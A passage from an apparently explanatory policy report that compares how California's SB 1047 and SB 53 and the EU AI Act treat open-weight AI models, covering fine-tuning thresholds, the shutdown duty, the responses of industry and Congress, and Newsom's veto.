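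The California Legislature listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these would have been decisive. The comparison with other companies could have been difficult for open-weight developers because closed competitors could include monitoring and account bans in their protocols. An open-weight developer would have had to show that it had taken reasonable care in other ways.

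Another August amendment excluded from "critical harm" any harm that the developer had neither caused nor materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. In Calvin's example, the original developer would not be responsible if a criminal modified a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The exclusion resembles the marginal-risk test that NTIA used in its review of open-weight models, and it would have helped developers whose models added little to what was already available.

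Wiener also limited civil penalties to violations of the bill's safety rules that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $120 million, those maximums would have been $12 million and $36 million, which Meta could easily have afforded. But the Attorney General could also have sought damages, punitive damages and a court order against a release, so a developer risked much more than the penalty.

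### The letter from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face

Three of the organisations that had defended open models in Brussels wrote to Wiener on 8 August, a week before Calvin's overview of the amendments. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the aim of responsible development and praised CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill would have created. They wanted lawmakers to divide responsibility according to each party's ability to cause or prevent harm, and did not ask for an exemption for open models.

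Their first specific complaint was about "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined only by what it did not mean. They asked for a clearer definition. The August amendments replaced the phrase with a standard that courts already knew, although applying it to open-weight models would have been new to them.

They also objected that developers would have to certify outcomes they couldn't control. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot give assurance that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. The comparison is weak because a criminal can write the same note with a pen, whereas SB 1047 was meant to address models that might make mass killing easier.

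The letter was more convincing on testing. The July text required a developer to identify, before training began, tests sufficient to provide reasonable assurance about its model and all derivatives. Mozilla and its partners doubted that a developer acting in good faith could do this. After the August changes, the developer needed a testing procedure that took reasonable care to assess the risks, and had to record specific tests before release instead of specifying them before training. But the procedure still had to cover derivatives, so that part of the objection still applied.

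Their complaint about the Frontier Model Division was partly mistaken. They feared that start-ups and academic institutions would soon pass the bill's compute threshold, and asked for a clear legal requirement to update it regularly. The July bill already required annual updates, and the agency could not remove the condition that a newly trained model must cost more than $100 million to be covered. Their case was stronger on fine-tuning, which had no minimum cost until August. The final text abolished the division and gave its power over the compute thresholds to an existing agency.

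Finally, they considered the definition of an "open-source artificial intelligence model" too narrow. It covered only models that people could freely obtain, modify and redistribute, but many developers attach legal or technical limits to their releases. They suggested consulting the Open Source Initiative on a broader definition, although the one the Initiative published two months later was stricter in most respects. Wiener dropped the definition, which did not disadvantage open developers because no exemption had depended on it.

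It is uncertain how much the letter contributed to these changes. Calvin credited conversations with industry, academics and open-source groups. But *SB 1047 is Amended*, by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, attributes many of the amendments to a letter from Anthropic, which develops closed models. The $10 million condition is the clearest concession to open-source developers, and Calvin listed it under that heading.

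### Meta's objections and the remaining doubts

Meta objected more broadly. In a letter to lawmakers written before the August amendments, Rob Sherman, a vice president at the company, said the bill would make AI less safe and "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body. He also complained that the bill relied on non-existent standards and would fragment regulation.

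A start-up that built on Llama would have had no duties of its own under SB 1047 unless it did an enormous amount of fine-tuning. But if Meta had decided that a future model was too risky to release under the bill, the start-up would have had to do without it.

Sherman was largely right about standards. The final text required developers to consider industry best practice and guidance from federal bodies, but neither included an agreed way to test whether third parties could make an open-weight model dangerous. A reasonable-care standard can work without such a test, since courts regularly apply it to new technologies, but the first developers to release a covered model would have had to guess what a court would later consider reasonable.

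The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, because a developer cannot foresee every use of its model. But a law can hold both the user and the developer responsible. Penalties after the event are also a poor way to deter someone planning a mass killing, and only the developer can test the model before anyone else has it.

Ball thought the amendments left open models in "a kind of purgatory". The bill did not prohibit them, but developers would have had to answer for other people's modifications under standards that almost nobody could pin down. He feared this would amount in practice to strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness. He also pointed out that some technical protections against hostile fine-tuning might make a model less useful, and that the bill did not specify how much usefulness a developer had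 to sacrifice.

The final text doesn't support the claim about strict liability, because the Attorney General would have had to show a lack of reasonable care or an unreasonable risk. Ball also described critical harm too broadly when he wrote that it included providing precise instructions for a cyberattack. Under the bill, the attack had to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

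Ball's objection to the annual compliance statement was stronger. Developers would have had to assess the risk that their protocols would fail to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm. An honest open-weight developer would have had to say that users could remove its safeguards. Ball expected opponents of open release to use these statements against it.

Wiener responded to such criticism mainly by amending the bill. In an open letter, he had called open sourcing "a critical driver of innovation and security in the software world". According to the supporters' guide *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a developer could still legally open-source any covered model after testing it and reaching a reasonable conclusion about the results. Supporters also stressed that the bill would affect few companies. According to *Guide to SB 1047*, someone who neither trained a $100 million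 model nor spent $10 million fine-tuning one could ignore almost all of the bill, and only a new law could change that.

That answer suited people who modified models, but it did little for Meta, the company most likely to release a covered model openly. Ball thought a bill like the amended SB 1047 would be among the lightest possible responses if dangerous models already existed. He opposed it because he did not think they did, and he wanted lawmakers to wait for evidence.

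Several common claims about the bill were true of some versions and not others:

| Claim | Earlier drafts | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer is responsible however much others change its model | True in February; the 5 June draft introduced a limit | False above both fine-tuning limits |
| Developers cannot train a covered model until they know it is safe | False; they could train it if they took the required precautions | False |
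| The state could extend the bill to people who do little fine-tuning | Possible under the July text, from 2027 | False; they must spend more than $10 million |
| Developers must certify compliance under penalty of perjury | True | False; they submit a statement of compliance |
| The state can penalise a developer for breaking the safety rules even if nobody is in danger | True | False for civil penalties |
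| Developers must consider what strangers might do with a released model | True | True |

### The EU's one-third rule

In the EU, a downstream modifier takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, regardless of what that compute costs. The European Commission treats passing this threshold as a sign that the modification has significantly changed the model's capabilities or risks.

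A modifier may not know how much compute the original developer used. California's June draft required the developer to disclose it. The Commission's guidelines instead let modifiers who can't find out or estimate the figure use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. If the original figure is kept secret, a modifier can therefore become a provider by using less compute, because the limit based on the actual figure would be higher for any model above the threshold.

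The amount of compute a modifier can use before becoming responsible for a model grows with the original model's training compute under the EU's rule, while California's limit stayed at 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The two limits are equal for an original model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below SB 1047's threshold for coverage. The EU's limit is therefore higher for every model that SB 1047 covered under its initial thresholds. In this respect, California's rule was more favorable to original developers, as long as the modifier also spent more than $10 million.

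One company might train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of more than $100 million at the prices when training started. After computing becomes cheaper, another company might fine-tune the model with 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP for $20 million. Under SB 1047, the fine-tuning would exceed both the compute and cost limits, so the second company would become the developer of a new covered model and would have to test it, write a safety protocol and hire an auditor. In the EU, the second company would not become a provider, because it used only 29 per cent of the original compute and the limit is a third, or 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

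Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If another company modifies a model of that size with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, it uses 39 per cent of the original compute and exceeds the EU limit of about 1.27 × 10^25. The company then becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model and has to meet the duties in Article 55 itself. SB 1047 would have covered neither version, because the original falls below 10^26 FLOP and the fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered. Even if a court had added the two figures together, the total of 5.3 × 10^25 would have been only about half the threshold. If someone had used the modified model in an attack, California could have pursued the two companies only under its existing laws.

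## The shutdown duty in SB 1047

Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of it. Opponents called this a kill switch and warned that it would end the open release of large models, because developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. However, the bill's final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the training run and all copies under the developer's control, modified or not, so the duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

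The developer had to be able to shut a model down but could largely decide when to do so. It had to describe the conditions for a shutdown in detail in its safety protocol and publish the protocol, with redactions for material such as trade secrets. When shutting a model down, it had to consider whether this could disrupt critical infrastructure. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August text, notes that the bill did not prescribe a shutdown method. For a model on the developer's own servers, a tested procedure for stopping the software on every machine might have been enough.

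### How the definition changed

The California Legislature's February draft defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers and storage devices in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". A "person" could be any individual, company or group. Read literally, the definition required a developer to be able to stop every copy that anyone held.

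The literal reading was probably not intended, because almost every computer is in somebody's possession and the phrase would have limited nothing. The February draft gave shutdown duties both to developers and to companies that run large computing clusters, so "a person" may have been meant to cover both. In the bill's 5 June version, Wiener replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model "or a person that operates a computing cluster".

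The June version also excluded models obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. An ordinary open-source licence fits this description because anyone can accept it and nobody negotiates the terms. The California Chamber of Commerce still found the exclusion "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a simpler definition, which the Assembly adopted on 20 June.

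The committee explained that developers could now build the shutdown ability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of the model itself. It assured the open-source community that downloaded models would "not contain an immutable kill switch". But the new definition covered "a covered model" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer", so only derivatives had to be under a developer's control to be included. In August, Wiener extended that condition to covered models.

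### A release with 10,000 downloads

Suppose a company trains a model using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million. It offers the model through its own API and publishes the weights under an open licence, and 10,000 people download them. Researchers later discover that the model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Versions of SB 1047 differed on which copies the company had to be able to shut down.

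| Version | Copies the company runs | The 10,000 downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| February | Yes, unless it had validly certified the model as free of hazardous capabilities | All on a literal reading, none on Wiener's |
| 5 June | Yes, with a similar exception | None |
| 20 June | Yes | Probably none, but the wording was unclear |
| Final text | Yes | None |

The 20 June version of SB 1047 was unclear about whether the shutdown duty covered downloaded copies of a model, because it counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. Downloaded copies were therefore derivatives outside the company's control, which suggested that the duty did not apply to them. But an exact copy of a covered model could also be called a covered model, and the definition did not mention control for covered models.

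The final text required the company to be able to stop its API and any copies its staff were using. A full shutdown meant only that the model stopped running, but the bill's separate ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk would also have forced the company to take down its download page.

The 10,000 copies could have kept running, because the Attorney General could sue only over violations of the bill, and the bill placed no duties on people who merely ran a downloaded model. The state would have had to rely on other laws to stop them. Earlier drafts would have required the new Frontier Model Division to issue guidance on which AI incidents might justify a state of emergency, but later drafts removed both the division and that task.

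### The duty on data centres

SB 1047 placed a separate shutdown duty on companies that run large computing clusters, which applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The February version required the operator to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency". The June committee version limited the shutdown to resources used to train a covered model. The California Legislature's final text extended it to any resources used "to train or operate models under the customer's control". The penalty for breaking the cluster rules was up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones.

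This duty could have covered some copies that the developer could not shut down. At two bytes per parameter, the model in the example takes up about 2 terabytes, so most people who downloaded it would have to rent machines to run it. A data centre can cut off a customer even if the model's developer has no control over the copy.

But few of the 10,000 would have used enough computing power for the duty to apply. The least that could produce a new covered model was 3 × 10^25 FLOP, through fine-tuning. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so someone who only used the model would have to process:

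(3 × 10^25) ÷ (2 × 10^12) = 1.5 × 10^13 tokens

That is 15 trillion tokens. A popular chatbot service might process that many, but a small group planning an attack would need only a tiny fraction. The final text also didn't specify when operators had to use their shutdown ability, or require them to look for dangerous models among their customers' files.

### Objections to the kill switch

The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM had launched, raised the basic objection to the shutdown duty in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, issued before the June amendments. It wanted to know how a shutdown could work for downloaded models before lawmakers required one.

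Wiener replied at a public meeting on 30 May that the provision applied only to models in the developer's possession, and promised to make this clear, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. Mowshowitz had read it this way from the start. The Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) went further, claiming that earlier versions had "unambiguously required developer control". That claim is hard to reconcile with the words "a person" in the February draft. The supporters were probably right about Wiener's intent, but the critics had reason to complain about the drafting.

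The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz raised the matter again on 2 August in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The letter answered one in which Wiener had repeated that the shutdown duty covered only models within the developer's control. Ramaswamy correctly noted that the bill, as then worded, applied this condition only to derivatives. The August amendment fixed the wording.

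His other complaints about the kill switch were weaker. He argued that every developer would need one, because nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered. But coverage depended on the amount and price of computing power, which a company must budget for in advance, so only developers close to the threshold would have been in doubt. He also warned that hackers could exploit kill switches like backdoors in encryption. The bill didn't require developers to hide a switch in the files they released, which would have been a serious security problem. Such a switch wouldn't have worked anyway, since anyone who has the weights can choose the software that runs them. Hackers might still have attacked the shutdown controls on a developer's own servers, and the developer would have had to secure those controls like the rest of its system.

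Four days later, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* in Fortune (Li, 2024). She argued that programmers would hesitate to write code and collaborate if they feared that "the programs they download and build on will be deleted". She expected the kill switch to devastate the open-source community and make it harder for students and academics to study open-weight models.

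The AI researcher and author Gary Marcus replied in an open letter to Li that, as he understood the latest version, the shutdown requirement did not apply to open models outside the original developer's control. Brookings was more cautious about accusing Li of misrepresenting the bill, because the June wording was still current when she wrote.

Li's fear of deletion also had some basis in the court remedies. Until August, the bill explicitly allowed a court to order a full shutdown, or the deletion of a model and its weights, in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Such an order would have applied to whoever broke the law, normally the developer, so it would not have erased a student's copy. Wiener removed the explicit references to both remedies in August, as Calvin noted, although a court could still have issued an injunction. After these changes, nothing in the bill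 supported the claim that downloaded models would contain a kill switch or that their developers would have to delete them.

### Whether the bill favoured closed models

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that SB 1047 privileged closed models. The bill would have set up an advisory committee on open-source AI. Ramaswamy thought the committee's guidelines could only add to the burden on open developers, because everyone already had to meet the general rules. The guidelines would not have been binding, but courts might have used them to decide what was reasonable. The only specific benefit he found was a possible tax credit, which would have needed a separate law. This objection became much weaker in August, when Wiener cut the division that the committee would have advised from the bill.

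The final bill's shutdown duty was easier on open-weight developers. A closed developer with 10,000 customers had to be able to stop the model for all of them, while an open-weight developer whose model had been downloaded 10,000 times did not have to be able to stop any of those copies. Mowshowitz complained in June that open models were getting "a free exception" that undermined the bill's safety purpose. The narrower definition would also have excused a closed developer from stopping a stolen copy, but open-weight developers benefited far more because they deliberately release copies they can't control.

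Start-ups had a more practical worry, that companies like Meta would close off their models to reduce their liability and leave many start-ups with nothing to build on. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) described this as their ultimate fear. Shortly before Newsom's decision, the AI Alliance still warned in a statement that the bill would limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make them more dependent on proprietary ones.

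The fear that developers would withhold weights remained after the amendments because the duty to take reasonable care extended to what other people might do with released copies. Under the final definition, the shutdown duty no longer gave developers a reason to withhold weights.

### People who build on a model

One objection about shutdown remained partly valid. Andreessen Horowitz warned that start-ups might suddenly lose access to a model if the Attorney General ordered its developer to shut it down. A start-up that used the model through the developer's API could have lost access overnight. The bill didn't require the developer to give customers notice or compensation, and the duty to consider disruption covered only critical infrastructure. Customers could have read the published conditions for a shutdown, unless the developer had redacted them.

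Start-ups that build on hosted models already run some of this risk, because developers also withdraw those models for commercial reasons. People who build on downloaded models, the group Li had worried about most, would have been the safest from a shutdown because they could have kept using the weights without the developer.

The bill didn't define "controlled", so it was also unclear whether the duty covered models hosted by a third party. A developer might license its model to a cloud company under a contract that lets the developer end the service at any time. A court could reasonably have decided that the developer controlled that copy and therefore had to be able to shut it down. The cloud company's customers could then have lost access in a shutdown too, even if the same weights were available for download elsewhere.

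### Recall under the AI Act

The AI Act does not require developers to build in a shutdown ability before training. Article 93 instead allows the Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the provider. Although the measure is formally a request, a provider that ignores it can be fined. The open-source exemption does not limit this power.

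Article 93 is not limited to copies that the provider controls, so as written it goes further than SB 1047's final text. In the example, the company could easily restrict or withdraw the model by closing its API and download page and asking sites such as Hugging Face to remove their copies. Recall would be harder. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or its disabling. That definition covers finished systems, not models, but if it applied to models by analogy, a provider might comply by making a serious attempt at recall, even if some copies stayed in use.

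A developer trying to stop people from using a model it had already released could issue a public warning, offer a safer replacement and message everyone who had registered to download the model. Developers that check who their users are would have a list of people to contact. Businesses would often cooperate, especially if they feared liability for continuing to use a model known to be dangerous. Someone planning an attack would ignore the message, and people who got the files from a friend or through BitTorrent might never receive it.

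Neither the Commission's July 2025 guidelines nor the code of practice explains what a provider must do about weights that people have already downloaded. A provider could argue that a measure it cannot carry out is not "appropriate" under Article 93. The Commission could reply that the provider chose to release the weights knowing it could not get them back, and should at least do whatever it still can.

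## The veto of SB 1047 and the treatment of open models in SB 53

In August 2024, Democrats from California's congressional delegation adopted the open-source argument against SB 1047. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September without mentioning open source. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53. It has no exemption for open models, but it omits the SB 1047 duties that backers of open models had fought hardest.

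### The letters from Congress

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected to SB 1047 in a letter to Senator Wiener on 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that the science of AI safety was too young for such a law, that companies would have to follow industry and federal guidance that did not yet exist, and that the bill dealt with hypothetical disasters while largely ignoring existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes.

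Lofgren argued that small companies could use advanced models only because bigger ones had released them openly, and that developers would stop releasing models if the law made them liable for other people's misuse. She also feared that kill switches would ruin the businesses built around a model, since no entrepreneur would build on one whose developer "could pull the plug at any time".

Lofgren accepted that the risks of releasing dangerous models might justify such precautions, but thought the evidence suggested they did not. She cited the previous week's NTIA report, which advised against restricting open-weight models. The agency received more than 330 public comments, according to Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (2024).

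The NTIA report only partly supports her, because the agency had not permanently ruled out restrictions. NTIA had also based its advice on the open-weight models then available, which SB 1047 would have left alone. But NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence first, and a bill that could prohibit a release went further.

On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats, including Anna Eshoo of Palo Alto and Ro Khanna of Santa Clara, asked Newsom to veto the bill. GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this a rare move for members of Congress. Lofgren said the bill had "very little public safety benefit" (Roll Call, 2024). The eight also argued that it would encourage developers to keep their most capable models closed, and that federal controls on the physical tools for making weapons would be better protection.

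An Assembly committee amended the bill later that day, so Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again on 19 August, this time to the Assembly's speaker, copying Newsom. They credited Wiener with great improvements but still opposed the bill. They added that California could not stop someone in another state from releasing a modified model, which Californians could then download.

A California law could not stop releases elsewhere, but this objection also applies to federal law, which Lofgren and Eshoo preferred and which could not stop a release in China. The objection was also weak in the case of Meta, which has its headquarters in California and could hardly have avoided the bill by uploading its files from another state.

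*The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a From the New World post hostile to the bill, quotes Lofgren's remaining complaint that it would hurt open-source development "by applying liability to downstream use". Her description of the liability was fair, because the final text's duty of care covered modified copies.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom gave three main reasons for the veto. First, the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Second, it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Third, he wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

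He didn't mention open source, model weights, licences, modified copies or the shutdown duty. The closest he came was a general worry about curtailing innovation, which applies equally to closed models.

Only some of Newsom's reasons for the veto would help open-weight developers if lawmakers acted on them. A law whose requirements depended on where a model is used would put more of the burden on hospitals, banks and other users, and less on whoever released the weights. But a law that also covered small, dangerous models could apply to many open-weight models that SB 1047 did not cover.

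Newsom agreed with the members of Congress on the need for evidence. Lofgren had supported regulation "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same eight words in his veto message to describe the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. This could be a coincidence, but it is some sign that his office had read the letters. But he rejected their argument for leaving the matter to Congress, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted".

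The message therefore does not show whether the open-source campaign influenced the veto. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, so Newsom's silence does not prove that the campaign failed. But he was also under pressure from companies with no stake in open release, and any of the bill's opponents could claim the veto as a success. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) names OpenAI alongside Meta among the opponents, and Roll Call describes critics ranging from Google to Mozilla.

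There is better evidence that the open-source campaign influenced the amendments. Wiener's changes to the shutdown duty and the fine-tuning rule addressed complaints from open-source developers. The campaign did not persuade the legislature to reject the bill, which passed both houses easily after the letters from Congress.

### SB 53's different approach

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a working group whose three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, much the same test that NTIA had applied to open-weight models. Even so, MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, was surprised at how closely the group's principles resembled the vetoed bill (*California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, 2025).

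Wiener had introduced SB 53 in February 2025, mainly to protect whistleblowers. In July he expanded it using the working group's ideas, and he ended one announcement on social media with "No liability". The expanded bill would require developers to publish how they managed catastrophic risks, but it would not make them liable for harm their models caused.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human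 oversight.

Every developer of such a model must:

- publish a short transparency report when it deploys the model, covering such matters as its intended uses, its languages and any restrictions on use;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
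- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- let employees who work on such risks report serious dangers without retaliation.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. In their transparency reports, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

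*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the late changes. Wiener dropped the independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. None of these changes was specific to open models.

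SB 53 also casts some doubt on Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He signed it even though, like the earlier bill, it selects models by computing power and applies regardless of the setting in which they are used. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the duty of care over modified copies and the shutdown duty. Those provisions may have mattered more to him than his veto message suggested, although by 2025 he also had the evidence he had asked for. Closed developers had disliked the provisions too, so their removal does not show how much influence the open-source campaign had.

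California took up audits again a year later. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that on 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on who may carry out AI audits. One requires a state register of auditors by 2029.

### What SB 53 requires of a developer releasing weights

Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to someone else "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights clearly counts, since people who download them can do all four. Giving them to outside experts mainly for testing does not, so a company can let independent researchers examine the weights before it has to publish a transparency report.

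That report has to include little beyond what open-weight developers already publish in a model card, and a model card with the required information satisfies the law. In this respect, SB 53 is less demanding than the AI Act's basic documentation duties, from which the EU exempts ordinary open-source models.

Computing power used for fine-tuning counts towards SB 53's threshold. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for its first training run and another 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune the model, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

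The law is less clear when two companies share the training. Suppose one releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25. The finished model passes the threshold. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet it, and neither company has done so alone. On the most natural reading, nobody would have any duties for this model. A court could instead decide that the second company must count the original training run, because the law includes that run in the model's total.

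Under the same definition, people who fine-tune a model already above the threshold do not become frontier developers unless they use more than 10^26 FLOP themselves, so almost all downstream modifiers are exempt. SB 1047 would have made a modifier responsible at 3 × 10^25 FLOP if the work also cost more than $10 million.

SB 53 does not require the original developer to stop others from misusing or modifying a released model. A large developer must still consider foreseeable misuse, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes the risks of deploying a model. It must explain how it assesses these risks and how they affect its decision to release. The law leaves that decision to the developer, but the state can penalise a large developer that breaks the rules in its own framework. If Meta promised in its framework not to publish the weights of any model that could help an amateur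 make a biological weapon, the Attorney General could enforce that promise, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

A large company could also break the law by exaggerating how well its safeguards work. If it told the public that a released model could not help with a biological attack, but knew that cheap fine-tuning would remove the safeguards, it might be making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A reasonable mistake made in good faith would not break the law.

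The security duty covers only "unreleased model weights", so it ends when the developer publishes them. Until then, a large developer must describe how it protects the weights from theft or tampering. The EU code's treatment of weights that will later become public is similar.

Incident reporting under SB 53 continues after release, but fits open models badly. Developers must report unauthorised modification of weights that leads to death or injury, but if the licence lets anyone modify the model, as Apache 2.0 does, that modification is hardly unauthorised. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which could include an attack with a modified copy. However, the duty only covers incidents involving their own frontier models, and the law doesn't specify whether a copy that someone else has altered still counts as theirs. The deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the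 incident. The EU code specifies where signatories must look for incidents, whereas SB 53 lets large developers choose their own method, provided they explain it in their framework and follow it.

SB 53 has no exemption based on a model's licence, so the developer of a model released under Apache 2.0 has the same duties as the developer of a closed one. The law mentions open source only once, where it requires the state's Department of Technology to consider the views of "the open-source community", among others. The department must do this when it recommends each year, from 2027, whether to update the law's main definitions. Only the legislature can change those definitions.

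Smaller developers, open or closed, have another advantage because the penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A non-profit that trained an enormous open-weight model would have to publish a report and disclose incidents, but the state could not fine it under this provision for failing to do so.

### Reactions to SB 53

Meta had opposed SB 1047, but its spokesperson Christopher Sgro called SB 53 "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). Meta and OpenAI had not publicly opposed SB 53. Anthropic had supported it, and praised it for using disclosure instead of SB 1047's technical requirements.

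Hugging Face, Mozilla, Andreessen Horowitz and Meta are missing from the Assembly committee's lists of supporters and opponents. They had not registered a position with the committee but may have commented elsewhere, so the lists can't show whether the advocates and investors who fought SB 1047 were satisfied with its successor.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wanted SB 53 to reflect the roles of downstream developers and open-source models. They asked lawmakers to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models "substantially modified by unaffiliated parties". Lawmakers did not add such a clause. It would have mattered less than under SB 1047, because SB 53 did not make the original developer responsible for preventing harm from modified copies, but it would have settled which incidents a developer must report.

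The same associations complained that the bill was too lenient on small developers. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight, as proof that a company without huge revenues can build a powerful model. The working group had made the same point. But removing the revenue condition alone would not have extended SB 53 to DeepSeek's V3, which was trained with about a thirtieth of the compute at which the law begins to apply.

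### SB 1047, SB 53 and the AI Act compared

The table compares how the three laws treat one hypothetical model. A company with revenue above $500 million trains the model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of more than $100 million, and releases it under an open-source licence. "Code" refers to the EU's voluntary code of practice.

| Duty | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | SB 53 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
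| Exemption for an open-source licence | None | None | None for systemic-risk models |
| Safety plan | Written before training; redacted version public | Published framework, which the developer must follow | Risk assessment and reduction; details in the Code |
| Other documents | Annual compliance statement | Transparency report | Technical file, documents for downstream firms, copyright policy, training summary |
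| Limit on release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Only what the developer's own framework promises | Must reduce systemic risks; Code signatories must judge them acceptable |
| Modified copies | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | No duty to prevent harm | Must consider foreseeable changes before release |
| Shutdown | Must be able to stop copies it controls | None | None built in, but the Commission can request a recall |
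| Security of weights | Yes, for copies it controls | Framework must cover unreleased weights | Yes; under the Code, protection against theft ends at release |
| Incident reports | Yes, for copies it controls | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes; the Code sets deadlines by type of incident |
| Outside checks | Independent audit | Must disclose how far outsiders were involved | Code expects independent testing |
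| Maximum fine or civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

At this size, an open-source licence gives the developer no advantage under any of the three laws. The laws differ in what they require of the developer, and SB 53 is the lightest on almost every point. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could face an EU fine of up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

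SB 53 and the AI Act also differ in how many models they cover. SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute threshold. Llama 3.1 405B falls below it, so Meta has no duties under SB 53 for that model, although it is in the AI Act's stricter tier.

### Sites that host downloadable models

California has a separate rule for websites, such as Hugging Face, that let residents download the weights or source code of generative AI systems. From 1 January 2027, these sites may not knowingly offer a system that fails to put the disclosures required by the state's AI Transparency Act into the images, video or audio it generates. The disclosures are hidden, machine-readable marks that identify where the material came from. As amended in 2025, the act required them only from providers with more than a million monthly users. A 2026 bill, SB 1000, proposed removing that threshold (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB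 1000*, 2026). Hosting sites would then be responsible for checking far more models once they had reason to suspect a problem. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs asked for changes to another part of the bill, which would require providers to revoke the licences of some users who remove the disclosures. They argued that this conflicts with open-source licences, which are meant to be permanent. The free-software advocate Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, replied that they had misunderstood how such licences work and that the AI systems in question were not free software anyway. Someone who has the weights can often remove the step that adds the mark, whatever the licence, so the rule will work better against careless developers than against determined forgers.

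## What each group stood to gain and how its position changed

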